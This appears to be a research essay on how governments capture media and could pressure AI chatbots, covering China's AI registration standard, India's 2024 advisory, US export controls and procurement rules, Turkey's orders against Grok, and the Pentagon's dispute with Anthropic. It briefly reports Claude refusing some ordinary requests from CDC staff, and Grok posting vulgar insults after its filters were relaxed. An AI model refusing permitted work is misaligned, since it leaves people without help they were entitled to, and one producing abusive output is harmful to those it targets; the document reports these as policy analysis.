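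In 2007, Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela took the opposition channel RCTV off the air by declining to renew its licence. *Static in Venezuela*, a report by the Committee to Protect Journalists, calls the decision arbitrary and opaque. Other stations were waiting for their own renewals, and some cut back on programmes critical of the government.

Some parts of the country could still receive a second opposition channel, Globovisión, while the rest lost opposition television completely. Knight and Tribin (2022), in *Opposition Media, State Censorship, and Political Accountability*, compared changes in the two kinds of places after the closure. Lasting differences between them, such as wealth or old party loyalties, cancel out because they existed both before and after. Ratings fell for the pro-government channel that replaced RCTV and rose for Globovisión where people could receive it.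 Knight and Tribin report that, in election results, support for Chávez then fell in places with Globovisión relative to places without it.

The comparison shows only a relative effect. Chávez may have gained votes where opposition television vanished, so the comparison doesn't show whether closing RCTV hurt him in the country as a whole. It is also valid only if the two kinds of places would otherwise have changed in the same way. Still, the ratings suggest an explanation for the difference: when the government removed one channel, people who had an alternative watched that instead.

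### Why captured media did not save Fidesz

Fidesz lost the April 2026 election even though it still had friendly media outlets. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a review of the election by the campaign group D-Hub, reports that Fidesz's vote share fell from 54.1% in 2022 to 36.7%, and that it kept 52 seats. The review puts Tisza's share at 55.3%, about two points above PACE's figure. Turnout reached 79%.

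*Orbán's Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story* (Demeny and Krekó, 2026) points out that economic stagnation, corruption and poor public services were not new, and that in 2014, 2018 and 2022 Fidesz had successfully blamed them on Brussels, migrants and other outsiders. Demeny and Krekó think the main change was the arrival of Péter Magyar, a Fidesz insider who broke with the government in 2024 and then led Tisza. He appealed both to disappointed Fidesz voters and to people who had always opposed Orbán. By June 2025 a survey found that Hungarians considered him the more competent candidate for prime minister, which undermined the impression of competence that the informational autocrats Guriev and Treisman describe depend on.

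Fidesz campaigned by warning that Magyar would drag Hungary into war. But the share of Hungarians who perceived a threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026, and 62% rejected the claim that Ukraine and the West were trying to draw the country in. Magyar repeatedly told his supporters that smears were coming, so they recognised the attacks when they arrived. Demeny and Krekó also argue that the propaganda misled Fidesz's own leaders, who failed to see Tisza's appeal because they had heard for so long that the opposition was weak.

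This account is plausible, but it explains one election after the fact. Fear of war could have faded for reasons unrelated to the campaign, and nobody has measured how many votes the captured media won for Fidesz. The number could have been large even though Fidesz finished more than 16 points behind, because the party would presumably have done worse with less help.

Fidesz's control also had gaps. *Breaking the Spell* reports that Magyar visited more than 700 towns and villages, that over 2,500 local groups campaigned for Tisza, and that the party filled social media with videos and livestreams. Tech Policy Press' *Old Tricks, New Tech* describes the internet as the only place where journalists in captured media systems had a haven for publishing stories and earning advertising revenue for more than a decade. Hungarians who distrusted public television could get their news elsewhere, much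 as some Venezuelans could turn to Globovisión.

When Magyar won, his government inherited its predecessor's power to decide what public broadcasters could air, and used it. In July 2026 it told the state television and radio stations to suspend all their news programmes for the time being, as Lercher (2026) reported in *«Schluss mit Propaganda»* ("An end to propaganda").

### Uncensored news that students did not read

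An alternative source helps only if people use it. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, ran an experiment that gave university students in China free access to the uncensored internet. Access alone did not lead the students to seek out politically sensitive information, but temporary encouragement did, and they kept reading blocked websites after the incentives ended (summarized by Stanford University's SCCEI in *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*).

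Students newly exposed to the uncensored internet were 42% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64% more likely to consider studying abroad, and they became more pessimistic about China's economy and government. They passed on only a little of what they had learned. Using a simple model with low demand for uncensored information and modest word of mouth, Chen and Yang concluded that Chinese censorship could survive even if many citizens had an uncensored connection. Yang told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look."

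University students may be more curious than the average citizen, or more cautious about what they read. The experiment also measured knowledge, attitudes and plans in a country where voters cannot remove the government. Still, it weakens the assumption in much of the theory that people will go to whichever source has the news, because the students had access to such a source and mostly didn't use it until someone encouraged them.

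### What carries over to chatbots

*The Architecture of Media Capture* (Dragomir, 2026) describes media capture as a mix of financial, regulatory and ownership instruments, and counts technology billionaires among those who now use them. Governments can apply the same instruments to AI companies. The Hungarian study also suggests a way to detect the result. Auditors could put the same questions to a chatbot before and after its developer won a government contract or changed owners, and to a rival chatbot whose developer had no such change. If only the first chatbot became gentler about official corruption, a general change in how companies build chatbots would be unlikely to explain the difference. The auditors would need to start collecting answers before the contract or change of ownership, because most chatbot answers are not archived the way newspapers are.

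The Peruvian evidence is harder to apply to chatbots, because they answer people privately. If a chatbot truthfully tells a million people about a minister's bribes, each of them may not know that anyone else knows. An honest chatbot is therefore probably a weaker check on a government than an honest television channel with the same audience, and an incumbent should be willing to pay less to silence it. Privacy also makes a chatbot's slant harder to detect. PACE could report the parties' shares of airtime on M1 because everyone received the same broadcast, but a chatbot's answers vary with the wording of the question and the earlier conversation.

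Argentina's newspapers seem to have protected the government by giving scandals less space. A chatbot could do something similar by mentioning an inquiry in the last sentence of its answer, or only when the user asks a second time. Counting refusals would not detect this, and a chatbot has no front page to measure, so an audit would have to score how prominently and fully each answer covered the subject.

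Readers of *Magyar Nemzet* could find out who owned it and allow for its bias. In Gehlbach and Sonin's model, this kind of knowledge keeps a government from lying too much. Someone who uses a ministry's chatbot may not know which company built the underlying model, let alone who that company's largest customers are. The government could then slant the chatbot's answers further before users started to leave.

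Chatbot users also usually choose the topic, whereas a front page puts a scandal in front of people who weren't looking for it. Censoring a chatbot's answers therefore affects only people who already have some reason to ask. In Russia, NTV had more influence on people who knew less about politics, and those may be the people least likely to ask a chatbot about public contracts. This should limit what an incumbent gains by censoring answers. The limit would be weaker for a chatbot that selects the topics itself, for instance in a daily news summary, because it works much more like a newspaper.

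The closure of RCTV was obvious to Venezuelans because another channel took its place, and those who could receive Globovisión watched more of it. When a chatbot starts leaving out information, its users get no such signal, so they may not know to switch to another one, even though switching would take seconds.

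## Licensing and approval rules for AI models

Hugo Chávez could take RCTV off the air because a television station needs a licence. In most countries, a company can put a chatbot online without government approval. The main exception is China, where companies must register a chatbot before offering it to the public. India's government asked for something similar in March 2024 but dropped the idea two weeks later. In June 2026, US export controls led the AI company Anthropic to switch off two of its models for every user. These governments all gave reasons other than staying in office, so it matters how each rule is worded and whether anyone independent can overrule the officials who apply it.

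### China's registration system

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They do not cover research, internal company use or products offered only abroad. Seven central government bodies issued the Measures, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator.

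Article 4 of the Measures requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image, undermines social stability or is "fake and harmful". The Measures don't define harm to the nation's image, so an official could decide that an accurate answer about a corrupt minister causes it, even if the answer incites nobody.

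Under Article 17, a service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and complete a filing. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that companies in fact file twice, once for the algorithm with the national regulator and once for the generative service with its provincial office. Filing works as a licence because regulators take down services that haven't done it.

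Inspectors can ask a company to explain where its training data came from and how its staff labelled it. A company that finds its chatbot producing illegal content must stop the output, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. Penalties range from a warning to an order suspending the service, with criminal prosecution where other laws provide for it. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have other agencies block it.

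The Measures let users complain that a chatbot has broken the rules, but not that it withheld something true. They give companies no procedure for appealing a decision. A company could try to sue under China's general administrative law, but the ruling party also controls the courts.

### The examination a Chinese model has to pass

The national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) turns Article 4 into a test. It took effect in November 2025 and lists 31 risks. Eight are classed as violations of socialist core values and repeat most of Article 4's wording. The others include discrimination, privacy breaches and theft of trade secrets.

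The rules require a company to sample each source of training text before collecting from it, and the company may not use a source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must then filter the text it collects. To test the finished model, the company must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of the eight political risks, and update it every month. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks.

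This pass rate applies to "model-generated content", meaning the model's direct output before any other processing. A company therefore can't pass by filtering the model's output. It has to change the model itself, and if it later publishes the weights, people who download them in other countries get those changes too. The standard also requires filters, including a library of at least 10,000 keywords that the company updates every week.

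The standard discourages developers from building a model that refuses every political question. It requires two further sets of at least 500 questions each, with at least 300 sampled from each set for testing. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions in the first set, which cover the political risks and discrimination. It should refuse no more than 5% of those in the second, which must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". Developers therefore have to teach a model to talk about the political system in terms that the examiners will accept. An audit that only counts refusals, as some tests of Chinese models do, would miss this training.

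The percentages depend on someone's judgment of whether each answer harms the national image. Under the standard, companies write their own criteria for this judgment, but an official can later disagree with them. A cautious company will probably set stricter criteria than the regulator would have.

It is also unclear how strictly officials apply the standard. The 90% pass rate is in the main text, but the refusal limits appear only in an appendix offered "for reference". The standard's translators at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, question whether the stricter measures can be enforced in such a competitive industry. Some of the companies tested under the standard also helped draft it, including Alibaba's cloud company, Baidu and DeepSeek, alongside a research institute of the police ministry.

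### How many models pass, and what happens to the rest

By the end of October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had registered with local offices, a lighter procedure for products that run on an already filed model. Ten months earlier the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The regulator's notice gives no figure for rejections.

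In Besley and Prat's model, buying off many suppliers would be very expensive, but a government that issues licences doesn't have to pay any of them. If one supplier answers when the others stay quiet, the regulator will notice and shut it down.

The regulator enforces the rules partly through campaigns. In April 2025 it began one against the abuse of AI, and by 20 June it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed 960,000 items of content and acted against 3,700 accounts (Jiang, 2025, *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*). In Shanghai, the campaign's six targets included unregistered AI services, apps that undress people in photographs, and tools that clone a face or voice without permission (TechNode, 2025).

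A second campaign, in 2026, listed failure to register as its first target. Its initial phase dealt with more than 14,000 products, according to Xinhua's official summary, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Huawei added a registration check to its app store, so an unregistered chatbot may now fail to reach users even if no official reviews it.

These totals don't show how often the regulator acted for political reasons, because they combine unregistered chatbots with fraud, sexual images and faked voices, which most governments would want to stop. China also has no competitive national election for the rules to distort, and its party and state are so closely joined that protecting the nation's image is much the same as protecting the incumbent. If an elected government copied the design, its officials could use the rules to treat criticism of the governing party as harm to the country.

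### India's two weeks of required permission

In early 2024 someone asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. According to the German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen, Gemini answered that Modi had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". The junior minister for information technology, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, called the answer a direct violation of India's rules for online platforms.

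On 1 March the ministry told platforms in an advisory to get its "explicit permission" before offering Indian users any untested or unreliable AI model. Tech Policy Press reports that the ministry also told them to prevent bias, avoid threatening the integrity of elections and label synthetic media. The advisory included no test for deciding which models were unreliable and no procedure for appealing a refusal. Voting in a general election was due to begin the following month.

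The argument over Gemini may not have been the ministry's only reason for issuing the advisory. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes it as a continuation of a December 2023 advisory about deepfakes, which predated that argument. IAPP also notes that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law. But this one referred platforms to their existing legal duties, and a platform that neglects those duties can lose its protection from liability for what users post. A large company would therefore have had reason to comply even if it doubted that the ministry could compel it.

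The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March. According to the business news site Inc42, the new version dropped the need for permission and the status report that platforms were supposed to submit. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, takes the withdrawal as evidence of the government's agility. The withdrawal was quick, but no court or legislature had ordered it, so the ministry could have kept the requirement through the election. There is no public record of the ministry refusing permission to any model in those two weeks.

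### A voluntary review in the United States

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The order's stated purpose is to address software vulnerabilities. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) connects it to reports that leading models could find and exploit such vulnerabilities on a large scale. If officials and critical infrastructure operators see a model early, they can fix some of these flaws before attackers can use the model.

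Under Trump's AI order, developers that take part in a voluntary scheme give the government access to their models up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The order gave agencies including the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the standards institute NIST 60 days to prepare. The agencies are to test models for "advanced cyber capabilities" to decide which ones the scheme covers, according to Burg and Worcester's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (2026). The test does not cover models' political answers, although the government's rules for buying AI do.

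The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order is expressly not intended to create a mandatory licensing or permit system. A company that declines faces no penalty under the order, so it has nothing to appeal.

Industry had already shown that it could push back. An earlier draft proposed a 90-day window, and PPC Land reports that Trump delayed signing after objections from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, and others. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, PBS reported. But TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* calls the order "voluntary on paper" and predicts that it will influence how companies build and release models. A developer might well hesitate to refuse a government that can hurt it in other ways.

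### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those other ways when it barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models entirely late that evening. US export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States. DW reports that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

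*US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026) reports that the department was concerned that users could jailbreak the models, or get round their safeguards, and put them to malicious use. After two weeks it let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. It withdrew all the controls on 30 June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger of a product reaching people who should not have it, in a letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

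Nobody has shown that the controls had a partisan purpose. The security concern was plausible for models this capable, and the government lifted the ban within three weeks. According to DW, officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which makes it less likely that they simply wanted to punish Anthropic. That evidence is weakened by the fact that OpenAI received only a request, while Anthropic received an order.

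Official discretion is still a concern. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. In AI research, alignment usually means that a model does what its developers intend, and here it may have meant only that Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards. But "US interests" is about as vague as "the nation's image", and an official who disliked a model's political answers could use the same phrase against it.

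Companies have little legal recourse against a bad decision. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which underlies such controls, allows up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation, so few companies would ignore an order while they contested it. The act also exempts most of the department's decisions from the ordinary court review of federal agencies. A company could still sue on constitutional grounds, for example by arguing that officials were punishing speech. It would have to show that the security reason was a pretext, and much of the evidence might be secret. The clearest sign of a pretext would probably be that the government had taken no action against a rival model with the same weakness but answers more favorable to the government.

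### Turkey's orders against Grok

Turkey has used its existing criminal and internet laws against a chatbot, without requiring approval in advance. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on the social network X. In July 2025, after an update that reportedly relaxed its filters, it responded to Turkish users with vulgar remarks about President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk, and the Prophet Muhammad. According to the Turkish news site Bianet, the Ankara prosecutor's office asked a court for a ban on its own initiative, and the court granted it.

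The ban was narrower than some headlines suggested. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) says it covered some of Grok's content, and Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) gives the number of posts as about 50. According to the Stockholm Center for Freedom, the offences prosecutors cited can carry up to four years in prison. It is unclear whom a court would hold responsible for a chatbot's statements.

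A later order targeted Grok's whole account on X. It relied on a law that allows blocking to protect national security and public order, which Bianet calls a common justification for bans in Turkey. X had not enforced the order when Bianet published its report, and the order did not cover the version of Grok inside the X app. Bianet also says the July ban had not taken effect, whereas the Stockholm Center for Freedom had reported that the telecoms regulator enforced it. A company that earns most of its money outside Turkey can apparently be slow to comply.

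Prosecutors could find Grok's remarks because they were public, and a court could block them one by one because each had its own web address. Private answers in an ordinary chatbot have no such address, so a government that wants to control them has to act on the service or the model, as China's rules do.

### Using these powers against a critical model

Suppose a chatbot tells users, accurately, that prosecutors are investigating a transport minister, and an official wants to punish the company that offers it.

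| Power | What the official would have to claim | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration in China | The answer harms the nation's image or social stability | More senior party officials |
| India's advisory of 1 March 2024 | The model is unreliable or biased | The courts, or ministers who feared the criticism |
| US pre-release review | No claim would fit, because the test concerns cyber capabilities | The developer, by declining to take part |
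| US export controls | The model is a security risk in foreign hands | Congress, or a court on constitutional grounds |
| Court orders in Turkey | The answer insults the president or threatens public order | Higher courts, or in practice X |

China's rule is the easiest to use, because a true answer can still harm the nation's image. In India the official would have had to call a true answer unreliable. This is plausible, because a minister called Gemini's sentence about Modi illegal even though it only reported what some experts had said. Turkey's insult laws fit this case badly, because the answer concerns a minister and contains no abuse, but officials could stretch "public order" to cover it.

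The American official would have the hardest time finding a suitable claim but, if one could be found, would have the most power. The export controls, which came without warning or a public hearing, stopped every user from reaching the two models, whereas the Turkish court blocked about 50 posts. This is a good reason to judge a power by the damage it can do before anyone reviews it, as well as by how narrowly the law defines its purpose.

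None of these cases shows a government using an approval power to help itself win an election. India's comes closest, because the demand for permission came just before a national election, after a minister complained about an answer on the prime minister. The Turkish orders protected a sitting president, but from crude abuse that also targeted people long dead. A government may also benefit from an approval power without refusing anyone. An AI company with an application pending might soften its chatbot's answers, as some Venezuelan stations softened their programmes after RCTV's closure, leaving no official decision to challenge.

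Courts can be too slow to help even when they are willing. Turkey blocked Wikipedia in April 2017 under the same internet law that it later used against Grok's account. The Constitutional Court did not rule against the ban until December 2019, after the country had held a presidential and a parliamentary election with the site blocked. Anthropic got its models back after 18 days, but that can be most of the final stretch of a campaign.

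## Government contracts as pressure on AI companies

A company that needs no licence to offer its AI may still want to sell to the government, which gives it a reason to please the officials who award contracts. In Hungary, Fidesz rewarded friendly newspapers with advertising from state-owned firms. The best statistical evidence on AI comes from Chinese police purchases. The most detailed public record of a government turning against a supplier comes from the United States, where the Pentagon broke with Anthropic three and a half months before the export controls.

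### What Chinese police bought after protests

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied how local governments in China buy facial recognition. They matched almost three million public contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 companies that make the software, and found about 28,000 contracts with police and other security agencies. In one of these contracts, a city police department ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. To measure unrest, they used a database of events drawn from news reports, which contains 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020.

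Police might buy more AI in a restless city just because the city is rich or growing fast. Beraja and colleagues therefore estimated an equation of this form for each prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city:

purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls + error

The prefecture and quarter effects serve the same purpose as the newspaper and month effects in the Argentine study. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely increased before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

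Something else, such as a factory closure, could still have caused both the unrest and the spending. To deal with this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm may affect whether people in a particular town join them, but it gives the police no direct reason to buy software. The researchers used a statistical procedure to pick the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather variables and their combinations, then looked only at the unrest these predicted. The estimate of β rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. That range overstates the result's precision, because the procedure splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 different splits was 0.24.

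It is harder to tell whether the software reduced protest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make facial recognition look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that usually increases protest had less effect where police had already bought more of the software. An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. An equal increase in a combined measure of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras reduced it by at least half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

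AI purchases by agencies outside public security, such as hospitals and schools, also had no clear effect. This makes it less likely that places with more facial recognition were calmer only because they had more capable governments. But unlike the weather, the purchases were not random, and the simplest version of the result passes only a lenient test of statistical significance. Police forces also hired fewer people in the year after buying the software, and more of the new staff worked at desks. If this continues, fewer officers will be on the street, where they could refuse an order. Forethought fears that AI will remove the check that such refusals provide.

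The suppliers benefited too. Beraja and colleagues treat a police contract as politically motivated if it followed a quarter with above-median unrest. Within two years of its first such contract, a company had produced about ten more software products than expected (a 49% increase), about five of them for commercial customers. Part of this increase could come from having any government contract. But the police suppliers still produced about ten more products than companies whose first contract came from a non-police agency in a place with as much unrest. Adjusting for the company's size and the contract's value reduced the difference to four products, which was no longer statistically significant. That adjustment may be too strict, since the money is one of the ways a contract helps.

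Beraja and colleagues show that a government can shape an industry without bribing or threatening anyone. It buys products that help it stay in control, and the suppliers grow. The researchers do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability, and the technology they studied, facial recognition, does not give voters information.

### American rules against "woke AI"

The US government has used its purchasing rules to influence the output of AI models. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two conditions for LLMs that federal agencies buy. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes both. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological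 neutrality" requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into its answers unless the user has asked for such judgments or can readily see them.

The exception for judgments that users can see is broad. Someone who asks for a partisan speech can have it, and a developer can apparently give a model a political leaning as long as it tells users. The only example of an ideological dogma in the passages Harper quotes is DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion), a set of policies that Trump opposes. An official who applied the wording evenly would object just as much to a model that flattered the president, but one who wanted to please him would know from this example to look for pro-DEI bias first.

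In December 2025 the White House budget office turned the two conditions into guidance for agencies in memo M-26-04, calling them the "Unbiased AI Principles". The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for the rest of the federal government, spent much of 2026 drafting a clause to put similar conditions into its contracts with suppliers. The first public draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have covered every contract involving AI capabilities. A second draft in June focused on LLMs and drew more than 75 comments. One of these, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), came from an association of companies that sell to the government.

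GSA then issued a revised clause as a temporary policy, effective 19 October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking. Officials can also add it to existing contracts. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes the main changes:

| Subject | June draft | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | Banned embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" | Supplier must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively |
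| Suspending a model | Until the supplier has dealt with performance problems | At any time |
| Subcontractors | Duties depended on their role | Duties apply only if they handle government data |

GSA thus asked less of suppliers on political content but gave officials more freedom to act against them. The government may run automated tests that check a model for bias, accuracy, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", as well as for any other factors it chooses. The last item lets officials test for almost anything. A supplier could make every reasonable effort and still lose the contract because an official disliked a test result. Suppliers must also tell the government within seven days about any change that makes a model materially more biased or less truthful, or that weakens its safeguards.

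If the government ends a contract because the supplier broke its terms, the supplier may have to pay for removing the model. In one change, GSA capped this cost at 25% of the value of the affected order.

The Pentagon has kept the neutrality wording. In a 20 October memo, its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, told buyers that they must comply with Trump's order and M-26-04. According to Harper, he attached standard wording for tenders and contracts, which each part of the department can adapt to the risks of a purchase. Suppliers have to document how their models meet the principles, although a reseller will know less about a model than its developer. Civilian agencies must also still follow Trump's order when they choose what to buy, even though GSA's softer clause changes what suppliers promise.

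### Who decides what is neutral

A government has good reason to reject a chatbot that favours any party, including the governing one. People have to deal with the tax office, and their taxes pay for its chatbot, whichever party they support. If officials applied the neutrality condition evenly, it would forbid the transport ministry in the earlier example from telling its chatbot to protect the minister. Purchasing rules also restrict companies less than licensing does, because a company that rejects the terms can still sell to other customers.

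Buyers also need some control over a model's behaviour for practical reasons. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some requests from the agency's staff. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A public agency that could not ask for such changes would have to work within limits set by a private company.

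The officials who judge whether a model is neutral work for the incumbent. If a user asks only how a tax cut worked and the model accurately adds that it increased the deficit, officials testing for "unsolicited ideological content" might count this against the model. They could compare their results with developers' own neutrality tests, but the wording Will quotes doesn't require this.

Pressure on a government's own AI tools can also affect the tools everyone else uses, which gives civil-liberties lawyers a further reason to worry. The government is allowed to decide what its own chatbot tells the public, but if a developer changes a model's weights to pass a federal test and sells the same model to private customers, they get the changed answers too. A separate government version, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov, avoids this, but a small developer might not be able to afford one.

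Industry's objections were more practical. Will reports that several companies and associations objected to the term "unbiased AI principles", and it has mostly disappeared from the clause. The chipmaker Nvidia argued that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA moved in that direction. Suppliers evidently have some influence when they can all read a draft and object to it together, but a single company whose model has just failed a government test is in a much weaker position.

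### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

The clearest case of pressure on a supplier began with a dispute about weapons and surveillance. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Most of what is known about the dispute comes from internal emails and sworn statements summarised in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

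Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing laws. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

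The Pentagon also had a serious argument, because voters elect the president to command the armed forces and have no such say over who runs Anthropic. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. Commanders could hardly accept that requirement in an emergency. Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

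Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

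Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred companies that do business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The ban went far beyond cancelling a contract, since a company that sold boots to the army could no longer use Claude to write its advertisements.

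Agencies with no part in the dispute obeyed within days. The Treasury, the health department and the government's personnel office cut off access to Claude, and a State Department official told colleagues to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of court cases, Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

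### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on the same day in March. The California case covered Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's order to contractors, and the Pentagon's use of a law that lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems. That law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert such a system.

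Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond, and that the designation broke the law it was based on. In a four-page memo, the government's only written justification, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation or hide backdoors in it. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

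The officials' own conduct also weakened their case. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before he declared it a danger. The day after the designation was signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract to say "we are very close here". By April the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos. The government's remaining argument was that officials could not trust a company that criticised them in the press, and Judge Lin held that they could not impose such sweeping penalties on that ground.

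The government won on some points. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers argument and its claims against agencies that had taken no action or only temporary measures. She also accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

Anthropic's other case challenged the Pentagon's use of a 2018 law on supply-chain security in government purchasing. In April, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. It weighed the limited financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military gets AI during an active conflict. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order, in which the judges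 acknowledged that a refusal by Anthropic had prompted the exclusion.

On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude was a national-security risk under the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In their view, weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job, and he had not exceeded his powers under the law or the Constitution. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, disagreeing about whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

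The two rulings differ partly because the courts reviewed different actions. Judge Lin reviewed a government-wide ban that extended to contractors' private business, while the appeals court reviewed the exclusion of one product from the Pentagon's systems and supply chain. The courts also disagreed about how far to trust the Pentagon. Judge Lin examined whether officials believed what they said about sabotage and concluded that they did not. The appeals court was much more willing to defer to them.

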